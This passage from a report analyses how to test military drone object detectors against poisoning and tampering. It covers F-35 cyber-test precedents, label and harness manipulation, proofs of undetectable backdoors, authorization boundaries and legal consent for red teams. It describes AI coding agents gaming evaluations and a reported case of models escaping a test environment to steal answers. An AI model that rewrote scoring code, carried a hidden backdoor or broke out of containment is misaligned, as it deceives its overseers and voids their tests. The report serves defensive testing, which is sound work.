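The operational test office (DOT&E) describes cyber tests of the laboratory as well as the jet in its F-35 reports, which it took off its website in August 2026. In March 2019 an Air Force team carried out a cooperative assessment of the laboratory, and later that year a separate aggressor squadron did an adversarial one. In February 2019 the F-35's operational testers also ran a cyber demonstration on loading software onto the aircraft, using a test facility in Fort Worth. DOT&E reported vulnerabilities that the programme had to fix to make the laboratory secure, but did not publish what they were or whether anyone had managed to alter a mission data file.

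In 2021 testers also carried out both kinds of assessment on the F-35's mission planning environment, the computers used to plan flights. These computers and the laboratory stay on the ground, but testing them counted as part of the aircraft's operational cyber testing. Testers could cite this precedent to ask that the servers that retrain a drone's detector be tested as part of the drone. But the Air Force runs the F-35 laboratory on its own base, whereas a contractor may own the retraining servers.

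The precedent also shows how easily such testing can fall behind. DOT&E warned in 2021 that more frequent software releases could overstretch the cyber test teams and would make testing the development environments more important. In fiscal 2025 the F-35's testers completed only three of nine planned cyber tests, mainly because the team had lost staff, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*. That report doesn't mention the laboratory. If nobody has attacked the laboratory in a test since 2019, the results don't cover any automation the Air Force has added since.

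### What could model programmes borrow?

The most useful precedent may be DOT&E's description of mission data loads as "software components essential to F-35 mission capability". DOT&E treats testing them as part of operational testing. The Department of War's 2026 software instruction leaves it unclear whether a model's weights count as software. A programme that classed its weights as data would have to explain why they need less testing than a mission data load, which contains descriptions of radars.

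A dedicated laboratory would also help, because its staff could collect test signals or images, keep old versions and learn what normal updates look like. The laboratory would need control over its tools, though. Fenner could recommend a promising tool but had no authority to buy it, and DOT&E had earlier found F-35 laboratory staff working with cumbersome software and outdated or incomplete hardware.

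Separate regional loads also offer protection, since a mistake in one region's file need not affect jets elsewhere. A drone programme could likewise train separate detectors for different regions, but it would have to test each one. Separate detectors would offer little protection if they all started from the same poisoned model.

The F-35 programme also grades how thoroughly its mission data has been verified. Formal operational testing required "Level 4" data, but DOT&E proposed using a less mature "Level 2" load earlier so that test pilots could fly it with new software. A model could move through similar stages, first on an isolated test drone, then on a few operational drones, then across the fleet. Someone outside the training team would need authority to approve each stage and to withdraw a model. Public accounts of the F-35 process are clearer about who builds a load than about who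 has that authority.

Finally, the F-35's testers rehearsed emergencies. In a 2016 exercise, the laboratory used all its available resources but kept to business hours. In the 2019 exercise, staff worked around the clock to respond to a new or changed threat, and finished once they had uploaded the new load to the system that transmits it to units. A machine-learning programme could rehearse finding out that version 13 of its detector had learned from poisoned footage. Engineers would have to find the last clean version, repair the training data, retrain and test. That exercise should continue until every drone has installed the replacement.

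## Can the government's own test data and test software be trusted?

When engineers find that a detector has learned from poisoned footage, they retrain it and rely on a test to check whether the new version is sound. The test consists of images, labels with the correct answers, and an evaluation harness, the software that runs the detector on the images and scores it. All three are part of the attack surface, because someone who can alter any of them can get a bad detector approved without touching the detector itself.

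Suppose the drone programme's test set shows 10,000 vehicles, including 50 missile launchers, and a new detector must find at least 45 of the launchers to pass.

### Leaked test images

A developer who has the test images can train on them. Suppose a detector finds 60 percent of launchers it has never seen and all of those it trained on. If three quarters of the launchers in the test were in its training data, the detector would score 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 = 90 percent and pass. This could also happen by accident, for example if frames from one flight ended up in both the training set and the test set.

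Test results also leak information, even if the developer learns only whether each version passed. A detector that finds 80 percent of launchers on average has about a 5 percent chance of passing by finding 45 or more of these 50. If the developer submits 20 equally good versions whose mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 63 percent. With 60 versions, roughly a year's worth on a six-day retraining cycle, it is 95 percent. Real versions share many of their mistakes, which lowers these figures, but a test set that never changes still becomes less reliable with repeated use.

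A developer can also submit one model and deliver another. In April 2025 Meta took second place in a public chatbot ranking with a conversation-tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed from the one it released. Testers can catch a swap like this by comparing the hashes of the tested and delivered files.

### Wrong and altered labels

Suppose version 13 finds only 20 of the 50 launchers. An attacker with write access to the labels deletes 28 of the 10,000, all for launchers the detector missed. The harness now counts 22 launchers and reports that the detector found 20 of them, or 91 percent. A hash of the labels recorded before the test would expose the change, and anyone who remembered the original count of 50 would notice that launchers were missing.

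Honest mistakes are far more common than that. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, then asked five people to check each flagged example (or a sample of them, in the two largest sets). They estimated that 3.3 percent of labels were wrong on average, and about 6 percent in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Both figures are minimums, since nobody checked the labels that the algorithm didn't flag. According to Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a later effort relabelled all 50,000 of the same ImageNet pictures from scratch and put the figure at 11.1 percent.

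Labels for object detectors need a box around each object as well as its name, and the most common mistake is a missing box. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four standard datasets, two of them street scenes, in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. The last two columns give missing boxes as a percentage of the original box count. The stricter count includes only objects at least 40 pixels high whose type the annotators largely agreed on.

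| Dataset | Original boxes | Boxes after relabelling | Missing, all objects | Missing, stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (streets) | 39,597 | 63,348 | 57.4% | 2.4% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | 44.1% | 7.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| Cityscapes (streets) | 62,649 | 65,856 | 8.4% | 3.6% |

Part of the KITTI figure comes from areas that the dataset's makers deliberately left unlabelled. Most of the other missing objects were small or partly hidden, as vehicles tend to be when seen from a drone.

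When the box around a truck is missing from the test labels, a detector that finds the truck is scored as giving a false alarm, while one that misses it is not penalised. If the test images come from the same poisoned batch as the training images, as in the decoy example, the missing boxes make the backdoor look like correct behaviour.

An easy way to build a demanding test is to collect images that existing models get wrong, but some of those images may only seem hard because their labels are wrong. Guo found that 61 percent of the ImageNet pictures that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong were mislabeled. Someone should relabel the hard cases by hand before they go into a test.

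How much these errors matter depends on the decision. Penquitt and colleagues found that relabelling changed detectors' scores but left their ranking mostly the same. Northcutt and colleagues saw no change in ranking when they corrected ImageNet's labels, though they calculated that a modest rise in the share of mislabelled pictures would make a smaller model the better choice. A weapons programme usually has to decide whether one detector clears a pass mark, so errors that change its score can change the decision even if the ranking stays the same.

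Errors also spread when test builders reuse data. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced wrong answers in language-model tests to older datasets that the builders had copied without checking. Programmes that draw test images from a shared military repository could inherit mistakes in the same way.

### The software that keeps score

The harness must load the model before testing it. If the model file contains malicious code, that code runs on the testers' computer with the harness's permissions. It could read the label file and return perfect answers, or replace the box-comparison function with one that always reports a match. Neither attack would change the images or labels on disk, so their hashes would still be correct.

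A developer might well use an AI coding agent to train and tune a vehicle detector. Unlike the detector, the agent can search for the test answers on its own. If its only instruction is to raise the score, it may also find it easier to change the scoring script than to improve the detector. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) calls this "evaluation-mechanic exploitation" and gives parsers, metadata files and benchmark scripts as typical targets.

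In *BAITBENCH* (2026), researchers gave seven leading agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and judged that the agents had gamed the score in 57.1 percent of runs. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The tasks were artificial and every one offered a way to cheat, so the rate in ordinary engineering work could be quite different. But shortcuts were also common in the agent benchmarks examined in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026). An automated auditor found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on most of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. Repairs to four of them cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to under 10 percent.

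Isolation can also fail. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) reports that in July 2026, models OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face to steal the test's answers.

An attacker may find it simplest to change the score after the run is over. The harness writes its results to a file, and a release program or an official reads one number from it. Changing a single digit turns 0.84 into 0.94. If the harness saved the detector's raw answers for every image, anyone with the labels can recompute the score and find the discrepancy. If it saved only the score, they would have to run the test again.

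### What 10,000 clean trials prove

Now suppose that nobody has tampered with the test and the detector finds all 10,000 vehicles. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 10,000 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^10,000. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/10,000, so testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03 percent. (Imperfect labels would make even this hard to show. With 3.3 percent of labels wrong, a perfect detector would appear to fail 330 times.)

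The bound applies only to vehicles drawn from the same population as the test set. For a detector with a backdoor, the overall failure rate is

(1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*

where *q* is the share of vehicles that carry the trigger, *a* is the failure rate on ordinary vehicles and *b* is the failure rate on marked ones. In the test *q* is zero, so the result contains no information about *b*. In the field the enemy chooses *q*. If it paints every truck in a convoy and the backdoor is reliable, the detector misses the whole convoy, and the testers' 0.03 percent was still correct for the vehicles they tested.

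Testing with more images helps very little. If one truck in a million carried something like the mark, a set of 10,000 trucks would have about a 1 percent chance of including one, and testers would need about 3 million trucks for a 95 percent chance. Even then, they might not notice it. A detector that misses 3 percent of ordinary trucks will miss about 300 in 10,000, give or take 17, so a few extra misses would look like chance variation.

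### Can a backdoor be undetectable?

Testers can also look inside the model. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases even this can't reveal a backdoor planted by whoever trained the model, such as a dishonest contractor.

The first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The trainer adds a part to the network that reads tiny details of the input, such as the last bits of some numbers, as a message with a signature. If the signature is valid, the network gives the answer the attacker wants. Nobody can forge a signature without the secret key, so a tester who can only feed in images and read the answers will never find an image on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption nearly everyone in computing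 already relies on. A tester who can read the weights could find the part that checks signatures.

The second kind of construction withstands a tester who has the weights and the training data. The trainer uses the agreed data and the agreed algorithm, and cheats only when choosing the random numbers that the algorithm starts from. In one version, each unit in the network's hidden layer should get weights drawn from the normal distribution N(0, *I*), which has no preferred direction. The trainer draws them from

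N(0, *I* + *θνν*ᵀ)

instead, where *ν* is a secret direction and *θ* sets how strongly the weights lean along it. Adding a little of *ν* to an input then pushes many units at once and can change the answer. To tell the two sets of weights apart, a tester would have to find a faint hidden direction in noisy data, a problem called sparse PCA that researchers believe no efficient program can solve in the relevant cases. A similar construction for another type of model rests on lattice problems, which also underlie newer encryption standards.

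These proofs don't directly apply to drones. They cover networks with a single hidden layer of random features, while a modern detector has many layers and learns nearly all of them. The triggers are also small, exact changes to digital data. An enemy who paints a roof can't control the last bit of each pixel after the light has passed through haze, a lens and video compression.

Later work has moved closer to real models, at some cost in certainty:

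| Work | What it adds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) | Extends the proofs to a wider class of networks and to language models | Needs program-scrambling methods that are far too slow to use |
| Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* | Alters one layer of modern image classifiers; five standard defences fail to remove the backdoor without ruining the model | The researchers conjecture that nobody can detect it, but have no proof |
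| Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* | Proves that no test can reliably detect the backdoor in certain deep networks, however much computing it uses | The first layer must be a fixed random one, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences much |

Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness in the 2022 work, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing it out. In the lattice-based construction, someone without the key could efficiently find inputs that fooled the model at least as well as the backdoor did, so the key gave its owner no real advantage. Their own backdoor gives its owner an unusual advantage, the ability to make two very different inputs look almost the same to the network.

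A bribed labeller has much less power than a dishonest trainer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a backdoor which enters a model only through the labels of poisoned examples can't be hidden in this cryptographic sense. The model learned to recognise the trigger from a certain number of labelled examples, so a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. But testers have no such examples before an attack. Afterwards, they might have footage of the trucks that the detector missed.

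Defenders can also try to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues considered three ways in 2022. The customer could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm, but this works only if the customer knows which algorithm it wants. The customer could also train the delivered model a little further, but the signature backdoor can survive that. Finally, the customer could add random noise to each input, which requires knowing roughly how large the trigger is.

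Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, took a different approach, which is easiest to see with a linear function. For any such function *f* and any *r*,

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

A user who distrusts the model's answer at *x* can recompute it from the model's answers at random points, using an equation that relates them, and repeat with other random points. The attacker may have corrupted the answer at *x*, but can't have corrupted the answers at most of the random points without making the model visibly bad. The proofs cover linear functions, polynomials and some simple yes-or-no rules, but nobody knows such an equation for deciding whether a picture contains a truck.

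### What the department requires

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, the operational testers' manual for AI, distinguishes two kinds of test data. Developers and testers share the ordinary test sets so that both measure a model in the same way. The independent test sets must share no examples with any other data, and developers never see them. They should include unfamiliar conditions, may contain erroneous inputs, and should grow over time, which also slows the wear described above. A sceptical official would give little weight to any score except the one on the independent set.

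Operational testers and a "trusted agent", who helps build and maintain the test sets, must withhold and reserve this test data. The programme manager, whose system is being tested, sets up that agent jointly with the test organizations and also provides the test infrastructure. The manual has no specific rule for protecting the test harness or the recorded scores.

Developmental testers have guidance instead of rules. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats datasets as things to be tested themselves, and acknowledges that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It also recommends involving testers from the start of development. Early involvement is sensible for finding faults, but people who spend months working with the developers are a poor choice to guard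 the sealed images.

The department's Chief Digital and AI Office publishes some of the department's test software as open source, under a programme called the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability. One tool, DataEval, checks image datasets for problems such as duplicates and outliers. Another, HEART, runs evasion attacks on models. Because the code is public, a second team can repeat a test exactly, but a developer or an enemy can also study the test in advance. Testers who download a tool also need to check that they have the genuine version.

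### Keeping the test honest

| Safeguard | What it catches | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed images from separate flights | Training on the answers | Wrong labels |
| Two teams that label independently | Most honest mistakes, one dishonest labeller | A false instruction that both teams follow |
| Hash of images and labels, held by someone outside the programme | Any later change | Labels that were wrong from the start |
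| Detector and scoring program on separate computers | Malicious model files | Edits to the final score |
| A second team that recomputes the score from the raw answers | Edited scores, faults in the first harness | Errors in labels that both teams use |

Using separate computers is the least familiar of these. The first computer has the images but no labels or network connection. It runs the detector and writes out a plain list of boxes. The second scores that list against the labels and never loads the model file, so malicious code in the file can't read the answers or change the score. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) used a similar arrangement for AI agents. The agent could see one scoring program, and in some tests edit it, while a separate program in an isolated container recomputed the result on data the agent couldn't reach.

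NIST is also starting to offer testing on sealed data as a public service. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the agency's AI Technology Evaluation will grade models on exclusive data. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) says the first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, so a weapons programme would have to build its own equivalent.

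A cyber team can test the evaluation itself by submitting a detector it has deliberately made unable to detect launchers. The detector should fail. The team can then act as an intruder, a careless administrator or a dishonest contractor and try to get the detector a passing score, while the people who run the evaluation try to notice.

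## Where does the authorization boundary fall, and must testing stop there?

Before testers can attack the drone's model registry, its training servers or the computers that score its detector, they need to know who is responsible for the security of each one. The Defense Department assigns that responsibility using authorization boundaries. Each boundary contains everything for which one official has accepted the security risk of operation. Most of the places where an enemy could corrupt the detector are outside the drone's boundary. Testers may follow an attack across the boundary, but they need permission from whoever runs the system on the other side.

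### How officials draw the boundary

The authorization boundary comes from the Risk Management Framework (RMF), the process the Department of Defense (DoD) uses to decide whether a computer system is secure enough to operate. The framework replaced an older certification process in March 2014, and its rules are in DoD Instruction 8510.01. The *DoD Program Manager's Guidebook for Integrating the Cybersecurity Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2015) applies the framework to weapons as well as office networks, and one of its two worked examples is an imaginary unmanned bomber.

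The programme would first describe the drone's computers, software and connections, and rate how harmful it would be if an enemy read, altered or blocked the information in them. The ratings determine a starting list of security controls, such as login rules and encryption. Engineers put the controls in place, assessors check them, and the results go to an authorizing official, a senior government official who can approve operation, approve it with conditions or refuse. The programme then monitors the controls for as long as the drone is in service.

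The boundary has to be set near the start because it determines what the programme describes and what the assessors check. NIST's general guide to the framework, Special Publication 800-37, gives this decision to the authorizing official, though the programme usually proposes the boundary. The guide suggests grouping parts that have the same management and purpose, hold similar information and operate in similar environments. A connected system with its own authorization stays outside. By these criteria, the drone, its ground station and its maintenance laptop would probably share a boundary, and the labelling company would fall outside it because it has different managers and no connection to the drone.

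One weapon can also contain several authorization boundaries. The Department of War gives Navy ships and fighting vehicles as examples of platforms that may combine systems with separate boundaries. Similarly, the drone might carry a camera pod that another office bought and authorized.

### Inheriting protection from another system

Few systems supply all their own protection. Suppose the programme keeps its model registry in a government software factory, which runs in a commercial cloud. The cloud company guards the buildings, and the factory runs the login system. The registry's owners can record both as inherited controls and cite the existing authorizations instead of retesting the guards and logins. Other controls are shared. The factory might log every change to the "champion" alias, but someone in the drone programme has to read the log.

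Inheritance saves work. If 20 programmes using the factory each spent three weeks testing its login system, they would spend 60 weeks on a job that one team could do in three. The 2015 guidebook calls the reuse of test results "test once and use by all."

However, a programme inherits only the protection that the provider supplies. The factory may prevent anyone without the right account from changing a model file, but that doesn't mean the file contains a sound detector. Advana, for example, had no general accuracy checks on incoming data for a programme to inherit.

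Training data is also easy to leave out altogether, because security records describe the systems that protect the drone or exchange data with it during operation. The drone's authorization could therefore comply with every rule without mentioning the training repository.

### Has the new construct replaced the framework?

On September 24, 2025, the Department of War announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* describes it as replacing the RMF. The Department of Defense's *DOD CIO Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* sets out ten accompanying principles, including automation, the reuse of assessments, and shared services from which systems inherit protection. Inheritance would therefore matter at least as much under the new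 construct as under the RMF.

So far the construct has replaced very little. AFCEA, a military communications association, reported that the release was a two-page outline and a graphic, and that a government shutdown had delayed the implementation plan and funding. That November, Instruction 8510.01 was still on CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025). CSIAC's log of changes to the chart shows no replacement up to August 3, 2026. Manual 5000.103, issued five months after the announcement, still requires developmental cyber testing before every RMF authorization decision.

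Senior officials have also described the change as unfinished. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, told a conference that the department was "already moving out on overhauling" the framework and the authorization process, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*. Aaron Bishop, the department's chief information security officer, called the current process slow and heavy on paperwork in GovCon Wire's *DOW Preparing Major Overhaul of Cybersecurity Compliance Process, CISO Says* (2026). A drone programme seeking authorization in late 2026 would most likely still use the RMF, perhaps with more automated monitoring.

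The White House has also changed its own rules, which sit above the department's. Its memorandum NSPM-12 updates cybersecurity governance for national security systems, according to Edwards (2026) in *Hemant Baidwan*. That legal category includes weapons.

### Security controls for AI

NIST's standard catalogue of controls was not written with labels or model weights in mind. To fill the gap, NIST has proposed control overlays, which are ready-made changes to the catalogue for a particular kind of system. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed five, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The drone's vehicle detector would fall under predictive AI, and the team that trains it under AI developers. It isn't clear whether NIST has finished any of the overlays.

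NIST's draft Cybersecurity AI Profile is a separate project, which KPMG (2026) describes as voluntary. An organization could use the profile to set priorities and an overlay to choose controls.

Even a finished overlay would not automatically be mandatory for weapons, because an interagency committee sets the rules for national security systems. The committee builds on NIST's catalogue and issues its own overlays, such as one for intelligence systems approved in November 2023. Its March 2025 policy on unmanned systems, CNSSP-28, sets minimum criteria for protecting existing and planned systems against hostile electronic means. The drone would fall under that policy, but CSIAC's summary doesn't mention machine learning.

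The boundary also limits what an overlay can do. If an overlay required a signed record of every change to a label, the drone's authorizing official could apply that rule only to the computers within the drone's boundary, and the labels are elsewhere. The rule would have an effect only if the official responsible for the data repository adopted it or the programme wrote it into the labelling contract.

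Congress has addressed both the department's own AI systems and its contractors'. Section 1512 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorization act gave the department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to produce a department-wide AI security policy. The log for CSIAC's policy chart listed no such policy by early August, although the department could have issued one that the chart doesn't include.

Under Section 1513, which covers security requirements for buying AI, the department must build on existing contractor rules such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how companies protect the department's information. In July 2026 the department suspended the certification's second phase, due to start in November, and began reviewing the whole programme (Lopez, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026). By late October a task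 force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme's problems (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). AI requirements attached to the certification could therefore change too.

### Who is responsible for each part?

The table applies these rules to the hypothetical drone. "By default" means without any permission beyond the drone's own test plan. An asterisk marks an inference from common arrangements or the general rules, and a real programme could differ.

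| Place | Owner | Whose authorization covers it | May the drone's testers attack it by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data repository | The Defense Department, if the programme uses the War Data Platform | The platform's own* | No, they need permission to operate on an outside network |
| Labelling firm | A private company | Often none from the department, only contract rules on security* | No* |
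| Training cloud | A cloud company owns the servers, and the drone's contractor rents them* | The cloud service's, plus a separate one for what the contractor runs on it* | No* |
| Model registry | The contractor or a government software factory* | The factory's, if the government runs it* | No, unless the plan or contract gives them that job* |
| Update server | The military service that flies the drone* | The drone's, or that of the network the server runs on* | Only if the plan makes it part of the system under test* |
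| Onboard model | The government owns the drone, though the contractor may keep rights to the model* | The drone's* | Yes, on a test drone, within the agreed limits* |

Only the onboard model is clearly open to the drone's testers. The labelling firm may have no authorizing official if it works with unclassified images on its own network. During the certification review, the Department of Defense is enforcing NIST's rules for contractors through self-assessments and selected government-led assessments. A contract clause on protecting defence information and reporting cyber incidents also remains in force.

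Those NIST rules mainly protect confidentiality. A labeller who marks a missile launcher as a civilian truck doesn't leak anything, so the firm could meet every requirement and still deliver poisoned labels. For classified images, the firm would need computers authorized for classified work, and the table's entry would change, but the authorization still wouldn't show that the labels were correct.

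### A separate boundary for the test

The test boundary, the line around everything a test team may attack, need not match the authorization boundary. A DOT&E memorandum (2014) made operational cyber testing "independent of any requirements for certification and accreditation," the older terms for what the RMF now does. A system therefore needs operational cyber testing even if an official has already approved its security.

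The February 2025 guidebook for operational testers also says testing may reach systems outside a programme's accreditation boundary. It leaves planners to decide whether the attack surface includes the supply chain and equipment that plugs into the system. For the drone, they could include both the labelling company and the mission loader. Because planners make this choice, two programmes with nearly identical drones could test very different things.

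Developmental testers have similar freedom. The Department of War expects them to reassess risks after changes outside the authorization boundary as well as inside it. If a test involves networks outside the system under test, the team must confirm beforehand that it has permission to operate on them. The manual therefore expects some tests to cross the line. (Whose consent the law requires is the subject of the next section.)

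The F-35's cyber testers have already gone beyond the aircraft by attacking its reprogramming laboratory. A test boundary can also be narrower than the authorization boundary. For example, the drone's flight controls might be within its authorization boundary but on a list of things the team must not attack while the drone is flying.

On a closed test range, developmental testers don't need an authorization or a certified red team, so they could attack an isolated copy of the drone's update server there with far less paperwork. But the copy would not show them who has access to the real server.

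### Who tests a software factory?

Under Manual 5000.103, government teams attack government-owned software factories and contractors attack their own.

This division is practical because a contractor knows its own tools, can fix a fault quickly and may run other customers' work on the same servers. But a contractor that finds a serious flaw may have to delay a delivery, so it has a reason not to search thoroughly.

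The manual's rules are meant to limit that conflict of interest. Test teams must be independent of the people who develop the system, and the government must at least observe all the contractor's developmental cyber tests. The cyber working group reviews the contractor's test plans and works with the contracting officer on contract terms. These terms give the government physical access to contractor facilities, suppliers' development environments and cloud infrastructure, and require the contractor to support government-led tests in its own facilities. A programme should settle them before it signs the contract, because the contractor has little reason to grant access for free later.

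An observer can judge only the test that the contractor runs. If the plan covers the servers that compile the drone's flight software but omits those that train its detector, the observer could watch a thorough test and learn nothing about the detector. The working group has a better chance of catching the omission when it reviews the plan.

Ownership of a machine-learned component is also less clear than the rule implies. The contractor might train the detector on its own servers and upload each version to a government registry through an automated account. If the contractor's testers stop at the upload and the government's testers start with a model already in the registry, an intruder who stole the account's password could submit a backdoored model by a route neither team had tested. The two teams need to agree on which of them will attack the account.

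The labelling firm produces labels, not software, so the rule for software factories may not apply to it. Supply chain testing suits it better. The department wants those tests to focus on the parts and suppliers that could most affect the mission and that give an enemy easy access. A company whose junior staff can relabel every missile launcher would be a strong candidate for such a test.

### How wide should the boundary be?

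A narrow test boundary makes it clear who has to fix what testers find. If the drone accepts an unsigned model, its programme manager can order a repair. But if the labelling firm has a weak password policy, the manager may have no direct contract and no way to make the firm act.

Narrow tests are also easier to carry out. The F-35's testers were already behind on their planned cyber tests, and adding suppliers to each test would have made the backlog worse. Attacking a shared repository could also disrupt hundreds of other users. And once suppliers are included, there is no obvious place to stop, since the labelling firm buys software from other companies, which have suppliers of their own.

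The case for a wide boundary is that an attacker doesn't care who owns a system. An enemy who can't break into the drone can try the labelling firm or the registry instead. Suppose the detector depends on five separately authorized systems, and each official accepts a 5 percent chance of a serious break-in during the year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

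or 23 percent. Each official may have made a reasonable decision about one system, but nobody has decided whether 23 percent is acceptable for the drone.

Officials can also judge the same weakness differently because they protect different things. The repository's official might let thousands of people edit data that mostly concerns maintenance and spending. The drone's official might approve a detector because its file has a valid signature. Each decision makes sense on its own, but neither official has considered that one of those editors could change what the drone recognizes.

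Policy has moved towards the wider view. In slides published by CSIAC (2023), test officials call for including enabling and support systems when evaluating the attack surface. The Department of Defense's *DOD CIO Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* is meant to give commanders an accurate understanding of cyber risk to their missions. A detector that misses launchers puts a commander's mission at risk no matter whose computer the enemy used to corrupt it.

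The wide view is right for the map of the attack surface, because testers can include the labelling firm on a diagram without disrupting anyone's work or getting permission to attack the firm. The arguments about cost and authority apply to the attacks, and testers can answer many of those arguments by asking for access to one route instead of a whole system.

For example, the drone's testers could ask the repository's owner for a copy of the training set and an ordinary labeller's account that can edit only that copy. They could mark 50 launchers as civilian trucks, then see whether anyone noticed and whether the false labels reached a test training run. This would not affect the platform's other users. The drone programme could fix much of what the testers found by checking labels before training.

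Someone would still have to accept the combined risk. The drone's authorizing official is the natural choice, because that official approves the weapon that would fail. Programme managers must already give authorizing officials all current developmental cyber test results before each decision to authorize operation. The managers could also include results from testing the repository, the labelling firm and the registry, even though other people are responsible for those systems.

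## Who may lawfully attack contractor and commercial cloud systems?

Weapons testers need the owner's consent before they attack a contractor's server or a commercial cloud. US law makes it a crime to break into someone else's computer, and the exception for police and intelligence agencies doesn't clearly cover weapons testing. The Defense Department can get consent by contract, but most of its standard clauses provide for inspections rather than attacks. Cloud companies have also been reluctant to let a customer attack systems it shares with others.

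### Does the law exempt weapons testers?

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*. Its first offence concerns people who obtain national defence secrets by accessing a computer "without authorization" or beyond the access they have. Other parts cover obtaining information from almost any computer connected to the internet, and damaging such computers. Attempts are also crimes, according to a Department of Justice manual for prosecutors, so a red team that failed to get in could still have broken the law.

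Subsection (f) of the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* exempts any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a law-enforcement agency or a US intelligence agency. Testing a weapon might count as protective activity, but the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, for example, is neither kind of agency. The National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency and certifies red teams, but certification doesn't make a Navy team part of the NSA. The NSA's own staff would have a better claim to the exemption if another law or order authorized the attack.

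No court seems to have ruled on whether the exception covers a military test team. A federal prosecutor would be unlikely to charge a team for a test its commanders had ordered, and since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research. Neither gives testers a right to attack, and the act also lets companies sue over some losses.

The limits of consent are also unsettled. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who used his own valid login to look up a license plate for money had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use that database. A person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them. The Court left open whether a contract or policy can set those limits, or only a technical barrier such as a password.

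Suppose the drone's contractor gives a red team a login to its training server but bars the team from a folder that belongs to another customer. The login opens the folder anyway. It isn't clear whether a tester who looked inside would be committing a crime or only breaching the agreement.

### Whose consent counts?

In September 2019, police in Iowa arrested two penetration testers inside a county courthouse. The state's court administration had hired their company, Coalfire, to test its security, but the county owned the building and had not agreed to a break-in. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following January. The case was about burglary rather than hacking, but a cyber team could also get permission from the wrong organization.

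For the hypothetical drone, the list of organizations might look like this:

| Target | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|
| Model registry in a government software factory | The factory's owner and its authorizing official |
| The contractor's own training server | The contractor |
| Cloud account that the contractor rents | The contractor, within the cloud company's rules |
| Cloud company's hypervisor, the program that divides one physical server among several customers | The cloud company |
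| Labelling software that a subcontractor uses | The subcontractor, and probably the company that hosts the software |

Permission to attack a subcontractor's systems is difficult to get because the department usually has no contract with the subcontractor. The drone's contractor can't authorize an attack on the labelling firm's computers by itself. It would have to get the firm's permission in their contract, and the firm might need its software supplier to agree.

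A test can also run into this problem halfway through. Suppose the team gets into the training server with the contractor's consent and finds a saved password for the labelling site. The password may be the most valuable thing on the server, and an enemy would use it at once, but the team cannot use it unless the labelling firm and its host have also agreed.

The training server may also hold other customers' data. If the contractor trains models for a foreign navy on the same machine, it has probably promised to keep that navy's images confidential, and agreeing to a US test doesn't release it from that promise. An attack that crashed the machine would also delay the other customer's work.

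Storing data abroad adds another set of laws. If the labelling firm kept its images on a server in Britain, an attack from the United States could fall under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, which makes unauthorized access an offence. The US exception for intelligence agencies would not be a defence in a British court. Consent from the server's owner would help in both countries, but the firm might not know where its cloud service keeps every copy.

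### A red team's papers

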